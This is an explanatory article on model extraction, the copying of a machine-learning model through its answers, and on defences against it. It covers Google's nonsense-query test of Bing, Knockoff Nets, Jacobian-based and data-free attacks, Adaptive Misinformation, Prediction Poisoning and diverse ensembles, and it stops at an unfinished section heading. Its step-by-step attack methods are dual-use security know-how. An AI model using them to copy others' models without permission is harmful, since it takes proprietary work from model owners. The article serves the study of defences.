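# Synthetic out-of-distribution queries as a defence against model copying

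## How a model is copied through its answers, and what strange queries can do about it

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model through its answers alone. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the parameters and training data private, but lets customers send inputs and read outputs. A copier sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. The deployed model is the original and the second model is the copy. Researchers also call the original the "victim" or "target", and the copy the "clone", "substitute" or "knockoff". One family of defences against copying uses inputs that ordinary customers have no reason to send, such as random noise, photographs of the wrong kind of object, or nonsense text. Such an input is a synthetic query when a program or a person makes it for a purpose. In December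 2010, Google used nonsense searches, which it also called synthetic queries, to test whether Microsoft's search engine Bing was drawing on Google's results.

### Google's test of Bing

Google began to suspect Bing of copying its results in 2010, when its engineers noticed that Bing did oddly well on rare misspellings. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, the fullest account of the affair, gives the example of a search for "torsoraphy". Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a surgical procedure on the eyelids, and listed a Wikipedia page about it. Bing didn't correct the misspelling but still put the same page first. In October Google also measured a jump in how often the two engines agreed on their first result and on their top ten. This proved little, since two good search engines should often agree.

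So Google made up about 100 searches on which it and Bing had no reason to agree. Among them were "hiybbprqag", "mbzrxpgjys" and "indoswiftjobinproduction", which returned nothing or a few poor matches on either engine. Engineers then wrote one-off code that forced an unrelated page to the top of Google's results for each search. For "hiybbprqag" it was a page about seating at a theatre in Los Angeles. The made-up word appeared neither on the page nor in any link to it, as Google's Amit Singhal stressed in a post quoted in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*. Singhal compared the planted results to marked bills in a bank. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's web spam team, compared them to the fake streets mapmakers draw to catch plagiarists, according to Mintz (2011), *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results*.

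Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers used laptops at home to search Google for the nonsense words and click on the planted pages. The laptops had Internet Explorer and the Bing Toolbar, and the engineers left on the options that send browsing data to Microsoft. By 31 December, Bing was showing some of the planted pages for the same words, 7 to 9 of the 100 depending on when Google checked.

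Microsoft did not dispute the hits. Harry Shum, its vice president for Bing, wrote in Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) that the ranking used over 1,000 signals, and that a small part of them was clickstream data, meaning browsing records from customers who had agreed to share them. He called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt". A colleague, Yusuf Mehdi, denied outright in Bing's *Setting the record straight* that Microsoft copied anyone's results, and likened the test to click fraud. In an interview for Search Engine Land's *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*, Shum and Stefan Weitz, Bing's director, explained that Bing had no signal specific to Google. It recorded what people searched for on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and which page they opened next. For a common search, other signals outweighed this one. For a nonsense word there were no other signals, but even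 then the algorithm's confidence was often too low to use this one, which they said explained the ninety-odd misses.

The test proved that information had passed from Google's result pages into Bing's ranking. A handful of hits was enough, because an unrelated page does not reach the top for a made-up word on two search engines by coincidence. Cutts claimed about that much in *My thoughts on this week's debate*, and added that Google had chosen rare queries because they were the easiest to test and that only Microsoft could say how much the clicks mattered. The test could not show how much Bing's ordinary results depended on Google, because Google had picked queries for which Bing had no other information. It also could not show whether Bing was targeting Google or collecting clicks generally, because the engineers planted pages only on Google. For that, Cutts relied on a Microsoft research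 paper, which describes decoding search engines' web addresses to extract about three million spelling corrections from browser logs.

### From queries to a copy

Bing received Google's answers through people's browsers, whereas someone copying a machine-learning model queries it directly. Suppose a company has trained a classifier that identifies dog breeds in photographs, and charges for each query. A copier wants an equivalent classifier but has no labelled dog photographs, only a large folder of cat pictures. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that is much the same across kinds of model. The copier sends queries, records the answers, trains a new model on them, and often repeats the process with better-chosen queries.

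The copier first chooses which inputs to send. A photograph of a dog is an in-distribution input, the kind the company trained the original on and its customers submit. A picture of a cat is an out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, input. Some inputs are further out of distribution than others. A wolf is closer to the training data than a cat, and a cat is much closer than a handwritten digit. The query budget, usually written *B*, is the number of queries the copier can pay for, or can send before somebody notices.

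A dog-breed classifier with no "not a dog" category has to spread its probability over breeds whatever the picture shows. For a picture of a cat, the output might be 40% Siberian husky, 25% Pomeranian, and small probabilities for the other breeds. This full list is a soft label. If the service returns only "Siberian husky", the copier gets a hard label. After *B* queries, the copier has *B* pairs of pictures and answers to train the copy on.

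To make the copy, the copier picks a network, often one already trained on public photographs, and adjusts it until its probabilities match the recorded ones. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, −Σ *yₖ* log *ŷₖ*, where *yₖ* is the original's probability for breed *k* and *ŷₖ* is the copy's. For a given answer, it is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the original's. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or model extraction when it is done without permission. Companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper ones.

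The finished copy is tested on the real task, with photographs of dogs and not cats. Copy accuracy is the share of dog photographs whose breed the copy gets right. Papers often give it as a fraction of the original's accuracy, so a copy at 0.9× gets nine right for every ten the original does. Fidelity instead measures how closely the copy follows the original, mistakes included. A defence of the kind discussed here is meant to lower copy accuracy without making the original worse for paying customers.

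Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, spent about $30 on queries to copy a commercial service that reads facial characteristics from photographs, and the copy reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's accuracy. They also tested whether returning less information would hinder copying. On a task with 256 classes, copies trained on hard labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of those trained on soft labels. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 0.91, and returning every probability rounded to two decimals raised it to 0.99. An owner who relies on this defence therefore has to return very little information, which makes the model less useful.

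### Three kinds of query for a copier without the data

*Surrogate data.* The simplest approach is to send the original a dataset that somebody collected for another purpose, as with the cat folder. Orekondy and colleagues called their version Knockoff Nets. They trained four originals, one each on general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease, and queried each with 60,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet or OpenImages, two large public collections. The copier knew nothing about the original's training data or architecture, or even what its output classes meant.

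| Task of the original | Original's accuracy | Copy, ImageNet queries | Copy, OpenImages queries | Classes also found in ImageNet / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96×) | 73.6% (0.93×) | 42% / 44% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89×) | 65.6% (0.86×) | 1% / 0.5% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 15% / 6% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82×) | 47.0% (0.81×) | 0% / 0% |

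The bird row is the most striking, because the copy came within nine points of the original even though more than 90% of the species never appeared among the queries. The eye-disease row is weaker than its 0.82× suggests, because guessing among five equally common grades already gets 20%. Both the originals and the copies started from networks trained on ImageNet, so some of the copies' accuracy comes from general features of photographs learned before they were trained on any answers.

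Orekondy and colleagues also tried a copying program that learns from the answers which images to send next. It earned a reward when the original model's answer was confident, when the answers covered many classes, and when the copy's answer still differed from the original's. Against the bird classifier, it came to send more pictures of birds and other animals, and with ImageNet queries the copy's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. Knockoff Nets remains a standard test in later work. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one of two attacks in its experiments.

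*Small changes to a few real examples.* A copier who can lay hands on a hundred or so genuine inputs can multiply them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a digit-recognition model hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only hard labels. They began with 150 images from a standard set of handwritten digits, or in a second run with 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. They had the original label these, trained a rough copy, and asked of the copy which way each pixel would have to move to change its score for the assigned digit. The table of those sensitivities is the Jacobian matrix, hence the name Jacobian-based augmentation. Each image *x* then yields a new one,

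*x′ = x + λ · sign(J(x))*,

where *J(x)* is the row of the matrix for the digit that the original assigned and *λ* is a small step, here 0.1. The new images go to the original for labels, the copier retrains the copy, and the set doubles. Six rounds turned 100 drawn digits into 6,400 queries.

The copies reached 81.2% accuracy from the standard digits and 67.0% from the drawn ones, against 94.97% for the original. That is poor for such an easy task, but Papernot and colleagues wanted a copy whose boundaries between classes lay in about the same places, so that they could use it to design images that fool the original, and 84.24% of those images did. The method is now a poor choice for someone who wants a working product. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets, and according to *D-ADD* (2025)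 copies made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks.

*Queries from a generator.* The third copier has no pictures at all. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images; the original and the copy both answer; the copier adjusts the copy to shrink the disagreement and the generator to enlarge it. In symbols, with *V* for the original, *S* for the copy, *G* for the generator and *z* for the random numbers,

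min over *S*, max over *G*, of the average of *L*(*V*(*G*(*z*)), *S*(*G*(*z*))),

where *L* adds up the differences between the two models' scores for each class. The generator keeps moving to wherever the copy is still wrong. Nothing in this objective rewards an image for looking like a photograph of anything.

To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the original's answer would change if the image changed slightly, but can't calculate this directly because the original's internals are hidden. Truong and colleagues estimate it by nudging the image in a random direction and querying again. One nudge per image gives only a crude estimate, but it was enough, and it left about 71% of the query budget for training the copy.

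The results are good but take millions of queries. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 2 million queries gave a copy with 95.2% accuracy, against 96.2% for the original. On CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 20 million queries gave 88.1% against 95.5%. At the prices that Orekondy and colleagues quoted in 2018, $1 to $2 per thousand queries, the CIFAR-10 copy would cost $20,000 to $40,000, while the 60,000 queries of a Knockoff Nets run would cost $60 to $120. Twenty million strange images from one account are also easier to notice.

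### Why a copy trained on cats can recognise dogs

It is odd that any of this works, because a copy of the dog classifier trained only on cat pictures has never seen a correct answer. None of the answers the classifier can give is correct for a cat.

The usual intuition is that a classifier computes features of an image (the set of the ears, the length of the coat, the shape of the muzzle) and weighs them to reach a verdict, and that it does this for a cat picture just as it does for a dog picture. If it labels a cat "40% husky, 25% Pomeranian", the answer is wrong about the animal but carries information about how the classifier weighs pointed ears against a fluffy coat. The easiest way for a copy to match tens of thousands of such answers to varied pictures is to compute similar features and weigh them similarly, and it then classifies a real husky correctly too. This would also explain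 why copies trained on hard labels do worse, since hard labels leave out most of the information about the weighing. None of these papers proves this explanation, but it fits what Orekondy and colleagues saw in their data. For classes missing from the surrogate images, the pairs of picture and label made no sense to a human eye, yet the copy did well on real images of those classes, and its wrong guesses tended to be near misses, such as one comic-book character for another.

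The two groups seem at first to disagree about how unfamiliar the queries can get before copying fails. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and diverse set of images would do, while Truong and colleagues concluded that for a complex task the surrogate data must be close to the original model's training data. Truong's group tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, using data increasingly unlike CIFAR-10. Queries from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same parent collection of photographs, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Images of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. When the group blended target and surrogate images, the copy's accuracy fell as the surrogate share grew.

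These findings are compatible if copying depends on whether the queries exercise the features that the task needs. A million assorted photographs contain fur, feathers, wheels and sky, even if none shows a Harris's sparrow, whereas ten thousand digits contain none of these features. The difficulty of the task matters too. Truong and colleagues got a copy of the house-number classifier to 84% using only random noise as queries, and attributed this to digits being easy. Papernot and colleagues had tried noise on their digit model and failed, though they had only hard labels. Cat photographs would probably work well as queries for copying a dog classifier, and images of printed text would probably not work at all.

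### Spoiling the copy or exposing it

Customers send the dog classifier pictures of dogs, while the copier sends it pictures of cats. The company can therefore change how its model answers cat pictures and hardly any customer will notice, but the copier has only those answers to learn from.

The company can use this freedom to spoil the copy. It returns deliberately wrong or uninformative answers whenever a query looks unfamiliar, as in the defence called Adaptive Misinformation, and the copy learns false links between ears, coats and breeds. The company can do this without knowing who the copier is or seeing the copy, but it must sort queries correctly, because a customer with a blurred photograph of a rare breed may also look like a copier.

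The other use is to let the copying happen and expose it afterwards. The company needs test queries for this. These are secret inputs that the original and its copies should answer in the same way and that independently built models should answer differently. The company can train the original to give a peculiar answer to certain odd pictures, which is called watermarking, or search for peculiar answers that the original already gives, which is called fingerprinting. (Some papers on language models also use "fingerprint" for planted marks.) If a rival's dog classifier later gives the same peculiar answers, the company has evidence to show a court. Google used the same method, but its engineers could deliver the planted pages to Microsoft themselves by clicking on them through Microsoft's software. A copier with a folder of cat pictures will never happen to send the secret pictures, yet the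 copy must still end up giving the peculiar answers.

A single trick can serve both aims. When Weitz first heard of Google's test, he complained that it looked like a hack to confuse Bing's signals, and it did make Bing's results worse for a few nonsense words.

A third view is that a defence should not rely on queries being unfamiliar. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the Knockoff Nets experiments assume a copier who has none of the training data and does not know what the service is for or what its output classes mean. But somebody who plans to sell a dog-breed classifier knows that it is about dogs and can easily find photographs of dogs online. Such a copier would send what customers send, so a defence that treats strange inputs differently would have nothing to act on. Even without a defence, the copier has a reason to use familiar inputs, since closer data made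 the better copy in Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

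## The case for misleading answers to unfamiliar queries

Many valuable models are trained on data that outsiders cannot easily get, such as retinal scans graded by specialists. Someone who wants to copy such a model has to query it with other pictures. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) built a defence on this weakness, using the example of a dog classifier queried with cat pictures. They reason that anyone with a large labelled set of the right inputs could train a model on it, so the main threat comes from copiers who lack such a set. Because these copiers have to send unfamiliar queries, an owner can give wrong answers to those queries and spare nearly all customers.

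As evidence, they recorded the highest probability in each answer from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They queried it with CIFAR-10 test images, which stood in for customers' queries, and with two kinds of copiers' queries: CIFAR-100 images, as in Knockoff Nets, and images made by Jacobian-based augmentation. The test images mostly got high values, and both kinds of copiers' queries clustered lower. The comparison makes the defence look somewhat better than it is, because test images from the same collection as the training data are about as familiar as a customer's query can be.

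The owner chooses a minimum accuracy for the original model on familiar inputs. Within that limit, Adaptive Misinformation lowers the copy's accuracy by using a detector that scores each query, a second network that supplies false answers, and a formula that blends those answers with the original model's outputs.

### Scoring a query

The score is the highest class probability in the original model's answer, *y*max. The detector treats a query as familiar if *y*max is above a threshold *τ*, and as unfamiliar otherwise.

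Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and warned against reading it as a measure of confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but the score still helped separate noise from real digits, which usually scored even higher. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a random familiar image outscored a random scene photograph 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 85% for handwritten digits against printed characters, and to 61% for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. So the score is weakest when the unfamiliar input is close to the training data.

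Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened the detector with outlier exposure, a training method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The owner collects an auxiliary set of unfamiliar inputs and trains the original to give them flat answers. The loss is

average over training pairs (*x*, *y*) of −log *f*(*x*, *y*) + *λ* · average over outliers *x′* of *H*(*U*, *f*(*x′*)),

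where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the probability given to the correct class *y*. *H* is the cross-entropy and *U* the uniform distribution, so with 100 dog breeds the ideal answer to a cat picture would be 1% for each.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the detector's threshold in each case to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then counted how many familiar ones it flagged by mistake. Outlier exposure cut this false-alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar inputs in the test came from different datasets than the outliers in training, so the networks had learned something that generalised beyond those outliers.

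That depended on the outliers being varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Generated images also did much worse than real photographs. Even real photographs hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when they came from only the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure is a mild defence against copying even without false answers, because a copier can learn little from nearly uniform class probabilities.

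### Supplying and blending the false answer

The false answers come from a separate network, the misinformation model, written *f̂*. The owner trains it on the original's own training data, with the loss

−log(1 − *f̂*(*x*, *y*)),

where *y* is again the correct class. If the misinformation model gives "husky" 90% for a photograph of a husky, the loss is 2.3. If it gives "husky" 1%, the loss is 0.01. Nothing in the formula favours one wrong breed over another.

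For each query, the service computes both answers and returns

*y′* = (1 − *α*) *f*(*x*) + *α* *f̂*(*x*), with *α* = 1 / (1 + e^(*ν*(*y*max − *τ*))).

Kariyappa and Qureshi set *ν*, which controls how sharply *α* changes, to 1,000 in every experiment. Here is the calculation for a photograph of a husky and a picture of a cat, with made-up answers and a threshold of 0.70:

| | Photograph of a husky | Picture of a cat |
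|---|---|---|
| Original's answer | 92% husky, 5% malamute, 3% others | 40% husky, 25% Pomeranian, 35% others |
| *y*max − *τ* | 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |
| *α* | 1 / (1 + e^220), practically 0 | 1 / (1 + e^−300), practically 1 |
| Misinformation model's answer | 75% beagle, 1% husky, 24% others | 70% dachshund, 2% husky, 28% others |
| Answer the user gets | 92% husky, 5% malamute, 3% others | 70% dachshund, 2% husky, 28% others |

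The customer gets the true answer, and the copier gets a false one that looks just as plausible. With *ν* at 1,000, the blend acts as a switch, because *α* drops from 0.99 to 0.01 while *y*max rises by less than one percentage point. A blurred photograph of a rare breed, on which the original model is only 55% confident, is treated the same way as the cat.

The owner tunes the defence by moving *τ*. A higher threshold misleads more copiers and more customers. (Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering *τ* has this effect, but in their equations raising it does.)

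### Why the false answer should be unrelated to the true one

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who also devised Knockoff Nets, proposed the main rival defence at the time in *Prediction Poisoning* (2019). They assumed that an owner cannot know who is asking, so they altered every answer a little instead of sorting queries.

Their method aims at the copy's training. Each answer the copier trains on determines a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the copy's parameters. Prediction Poisoning looks for the alteration that turns this direction furthest from the one the true answer would give. The owner doesn't have the copy, so the calculation uses a stand-in network with random parameters. It tries each class in turn as the sole answer, picks the class *y*\* that turns the gradient most, and returns

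*ỹ* = (1 − *α*) *y* + *α* *y*\*,

where *y* is the true answer. The formula resembles the one for Adaptive Misinformation, but *α* here comes from a limit on how far any answer may move, and has nothing to do with whether the query is familiar.

In its developers' own tests, the defence reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy of a digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while lowering the original's accuracy by less than one percentage point. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the original's fell by two points.

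Kariyappa and Qureshi object that the altered answers still contain the true ones. Suppose the cat picture's true answer is 40% husky and 25% Pomeranian, and Prediction Poisoning moves 30% of the weight to "beagle". The copier receives 28% husky, 17.5% Pomeranian and at least 30% beagle. The top class is now wrong, but husky still leads Pomeranian by the same ratio, and the copy can learn from that. Orekondy and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10, at a setting that kept the original usable, their alterations turned the copy's training gradient by about 25 degrees on average, even when computed with full knowledge of the copy. A training step turned by 25 degrees still makes about 90% of the intended progress.

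Kariyappa and Qureshi measured the leak with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They tuned both defences to leave the original digit classifier 92% accurate. The distance between the true and returned answers to a copier's queries was larger under Adaptive Misinformation.

One result from Orekondy's group seems to contradict this. They also tried moving probability to a random class, which is unrelated to the truth, and it protected the model poorly. But every answer in that test still contained part of the true answer, and random errors cancel out over thousands of answers. Adaptive Misinformation gives flagged queries none of the true answer. Its misinformation model is also a fixed function of the picture, so similar pictures of cats get similar false answers, and the errors form a pattern that the copy learns.

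A network trained to be wrong still reveals something about the right answer, because a reliably wrong answer rules out one class. With only two classes, that would give away the right one. Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments used tasks with 10 or 17 classes, where ruling out one class reveals much less.

### How well it worked

Kariyappa and Qureshi protected four image classifiers:

| Task | Original's accuracy, undefended | Outliers used in training the original | Copier's surrogate queries |
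|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters |
| Items of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.5% | Japanese characters | Handwritten letters and digits |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 93.6% | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17) | 98.2% | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |

They attacked each network with Knockoff Nets, using 50,000 queries, and with Jacobian-based augmentation, starting from 150 real images. The setup helped the copier somewhat, because each copy had the same architecture as its original and the copies of the two larger networks started from parameters already trained on ImageNet.

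Each setting of *τ* gives an accuracy for the original and one for the copy, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. Against Knockoff Nets, Adaptive Misinformation had the better curve on all four tasks. As the owner turned up Prediction Poisoning, the original's accuracy fell towards 0%, because the method changed the answers for every user, including customers. Copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate at that point, which fits the complaint about leaked information.

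The most quoted comparison is on Flowers-17. With both defences set so that the original was about 91% accurate, the copy reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. Guessing among 17 flowers would get about 6%, so the second copy is close to worthless. But the undefended original scored 98.2%, so at this setting the defence lowered its accuracy by about seven points. The figures in the paper's summary, an accuracy loss below 0.5% for the original and a reduction of up to 40% for the copy, do not describe the 14.3% result.

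The advantage was smaller against Jacobian-based augmentation. When a copier using that method reduced each answer to a hard label, the two defences performed about equally, or Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better. Using hard labels did not help a Knockoff Nets copier, though it did defeat a third defence, Deceptive Perturbation, which alters the probabilities but never the top class.

An independent re-test gave a more mixed picture. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, compared both defences with a method of their own, using copiers with unrelated pictures and copiers with ImageNet photographs of the right classes. These are the copies' accuracies when each defence could cost the original one percentage point:

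| Task | Copier's queries | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other classes (CIFAR-100) | 89.8% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Matching classes | 91.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Other classes (CIFAR-10) | 55.5% | 52.4% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Matching classes | 64.5% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| 200 bird species | General objects | 58.7% | 35.3% | 44.6% |
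| 200 bird species | Matching classes | 59.7% | 46.2% | 50.4% |

On birds, Adaptive Misinformation was clearly the better of the two defences. It lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on pictures of general objects by 23 points, and that of a copy trained on matching photographs by 13.5. On CIFAR-10 the drop was only 2.5 points, even though the copier's pictures showed other classes. CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images only in subject, so the detector probably had trouble separating them without also flagging customers' queries. When the owner could give up five points of accuracy, the CIFAR-10 copy fell to 78.3%, which is still usable.

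### What customers lose

Honest users who send unusual queries also get false answers. With outlier exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier tested by Hendrycks and colleagues flagged 38.5% of ordinary inputs at the setting that caught 95% of unfamiliar ones. This suggests that an owner who wanted to mislead copiers on 95% of their queries would also give false answers to more than a third of honest users' queries.

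The original's accuracy would fall by less than that, because a low top probability also signals a likely mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that on CIFAR-10 a correctly classified image had a higher top probability than a misclassified one 93% of the time. Many of the customers who get a false answer would therefore have got a wrong one anyway, but they are still worse off. When the undefended original gives its answer a probability of only 45%, the customer is warned to check it. Hendrycks and Gimpel intended their score for such warnings, for example so that a diagnostic model could pass difficult cases to a doctor. In those cases, Adaptive Misinformation would use the same low probability as a trigger to give the doctor a plausible but false answer.

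Customers also lose the use of the model's probabilities. In the final version of their paper, Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that neither their defence nor Prediction Poisoning suits applications that rely on the model's confidence for later processing. A copier might keep only the confident answers, guessing that those are the true ones. To counter this, Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest flattening the original model's probabilities or sharpening the misinformation model's until the two look alike, which would make the probabilities even less useful to customers.

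Running the second network adds a modest amount of computation, less than doubling the work per query, while Prediction Poisoning requires gradient calculations for every answer.

### What the argument assumes

The case for misleading answers holds only under these conditions:

1. Copiers cannot get enough familiar inputs. Unlabelled ones would be enough, since the original supplies the labels. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that the shortage is real in practice, and Zhao and colleagues list copiers who imitate legitimate inputs as a weakness of such defences. Imitation can have a price, though. In a test on film reviews in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), choosing queries that looked more ordinary lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.
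2. The detector can recognise an unfamiliar query. The CIFAR results show how this fails for near neighbours, and one alternative is to train several models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, with no separate detector. The problem persists with language models: in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), detectors recognised queries generated from templates but largely missed those drawn from a fixed pool.
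3. Customers' inputs go on resembling the training data. If they buy new cameras or start to photograph a newly fashionable breed, the defence will treat them as copiers.
4. Too few true answers slip through to train a good copy. A detector that misses 5% of 50,000 queries hands over 2,500 true answers, and they belong to the pictures on which the original was most confident, which may be the most useful ones.
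5. The copier cannot separate false answers from true ones, or reconstruct the truth from them. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this would take far more queries and that the owner could ban anyone who sends so many strange ones, but they report no experiment on it.
6. Customers need only a label, and an occasional confident mistake does them no serious harm. That is easier to accept for dog breeds than for eye disease, where the scarcity of data makes the first assumption most plausible.

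## Training models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Adaptive Misinformation needs a detector to pick out suspicious queries and a second network to answer them falsely. An owner can do without both by training the deployed model to be accurate on familiar inputs and useless on unfamiliar ones, then giving every user the model's answers unaltered.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, based such a defence on the observation that copying methods rely on similar queries getting similar answers. A copy is tested on pictures that the copier never sent, and it can infer the answers for these from the ones it was trained on only if answers vary smoothly. The Ensemble of Diverse Models makes answers change abruptly between similar queries, but only for unfamiliar inputs.

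In the dog-breed example, the company would train five classifiers together so that all of them name dog breeds correctly but each gives a different answer to the same picture of a cat. A secret rule would send each query to one of the five. A customer who submits a photograph of a husky would get "husky" whichever classifier answers, while a copier who submits many pictures of cats would get contradictory answers from the different classifiers.

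### Measuring and training the disagreement

The five networks, or members, train on labelled familiar inputs and on a separate set of unlabelled unfamiliar ones. For a familiar input *x* with correct class *y*, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the *N* members:

(1/*N*) · Σ over *i* of −log *fᵢ*(*x*, *y*),

where *fᵢ*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that member *i* gives to the correct class.

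An unfamiliar input has no correct class, so the loss depends on how similar the members' answers are. Kariyappa and colleagues compare two soft labels *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). For lists of probabilities, this similarity ranges from 0, when the two answers have no class in common, to 1, when they are identical. With two classes, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.22, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have one of 0.99.

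The coherence of the ensemble is the largest cosine similarity between any two members' answers. If three members answer (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2), the coherence is 0.99, because the first and third answers are nearly the same. The second member disagrees with both, but that doesn't lower the coherence.

Coherence is awkward to train on directly, because it depends on a single pair of members, and which pair that is can change abruptly. So Kariyappa and colleagues use a smooth substitute, the diversity loss:

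log( Σ over all pairs *a*, *b* of exp(cos(*a*, *b*)) ).

For the three answers above, the diversity loss is 1.68. Training pushes each pair apart in proportion to exp(cos), so the near-duplicates get about half of the push and the other two pairs about a quarter each. The full training loss is the accuracy loss plus *λ_D* times the diversity loss, where the owner chooses *λ_D*.

If two members both spread their probability evenly across all classes, their outputs have a cosine similarity of 1, the worst possible score under the diversity loss. The loss therefore discourages the even outputs that outlier exposure rewards, and pushes each member towards classes to which the others give little probability. As a result, an honest customer who submits a very unusual photograph may get a definite label that depends on which member answered. Kariyappa and colleagues measured the effect on customers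 only with test images from the same collections as the training data, on which the members agree.

They found that even a large *λ_D* hardly reduced accuracy, and explained this by the diversity loss having a lower bound of 0. That bound is correct for two members. Five members form ten pairs, which raises it to log 10, or about 2.3, but the added constant doesn't affect training. The loss reaches its lower bound only if no two members give probability to the same class, which is possible for at most ten members with ten classes and only two with two classes. *New Model Defense Strategy Prevents Cloning*, Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, suggests that an owner could improve security by adding members, but the number of classes limits this.

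### Choosing which member answers

The service hashes the picture *x* to a whole number *H*(*x*) and sends the query to member 1 + (*H*(*x*) mod *N*). The same picture always goes to the same member, so a copier learns nothing by sending it twice.

The hash has to be secret, or the copier could sort the answers by member and train on the answers from just one. It also has to stay the same when the picture changes slightly. Otherwise a copier could send several versions of one picture, reach several members and average their answers. This rules out cryptographic hashes, which change completely when one pixel does. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested an existing perceptual hash, which is designed to give similar-looking pictures the same number, but rotating or recolouring a picture changed the hash too often.

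Their solution was a small classifier trained on an unrelated task. For colour photographs, the task was reading house numbers. Such a network still picks a digit when the picture shows a cat, and it usually picks the same digit if somebody tilts or brightens the picture. To spread queries more evenly over the members, each digit is split in two according to the network's confidence:

*H*(*x*) = *m* · *c* + ⌊ *m* · (*M p* − 1) / (*M* − 1) ⌋,

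where *c* is the chosen digit, *p* its probability, *M* = 10 the number of digits and *m* = 2 the number of parts. The brackets mean rounding down. If the network reads a cat as a 7 with 80% probability, the hash is 14 + 1 = 15 and member 1 answers. If it reads another cat as a 7 with 50% probability, the hash is 14 and member 5 answers.

### Why the copier's data look discontinuous

Kariyappa and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes of points on a plane. The undefended original separates them with a straight line. A copier who queries it with points from elsewhere on the plane gets labels that change at the same line, and recovers the line closely. The researchers then replace the original with an ensemble of two members that both classify the training points correctly but disagree away from them. The hash sends some of the copier's points to one member and some to the other,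 so neighbouring points get opposite labels with no visible pattern, and the copy trained on these labels has no meaningful boundary.

The same is true when a copier queries a dog classifier with pictures of cats. An undefended classifier weighs ears and coats the same way for every picture, which is probably why a copy trained on its answers can recognise dogs. The ensemble's answers come from five models that weigh these features differently and were trained to disagree, and the copier doesn't know which model gave which answer. A copy can memorise the inconsistent answers or fit a compromise between them, but neither helps it much to recognise huskies.

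This only works if the members disagree about the copier's queries, which are pictures the owner has never seen. Kariyappa and colleagues measured coherence on those queries. On all five tasks, coherence was much lower than for five networks trained without the diversity loss, so the disagreement had carried over to new data.

### How much protection the ensemble gave

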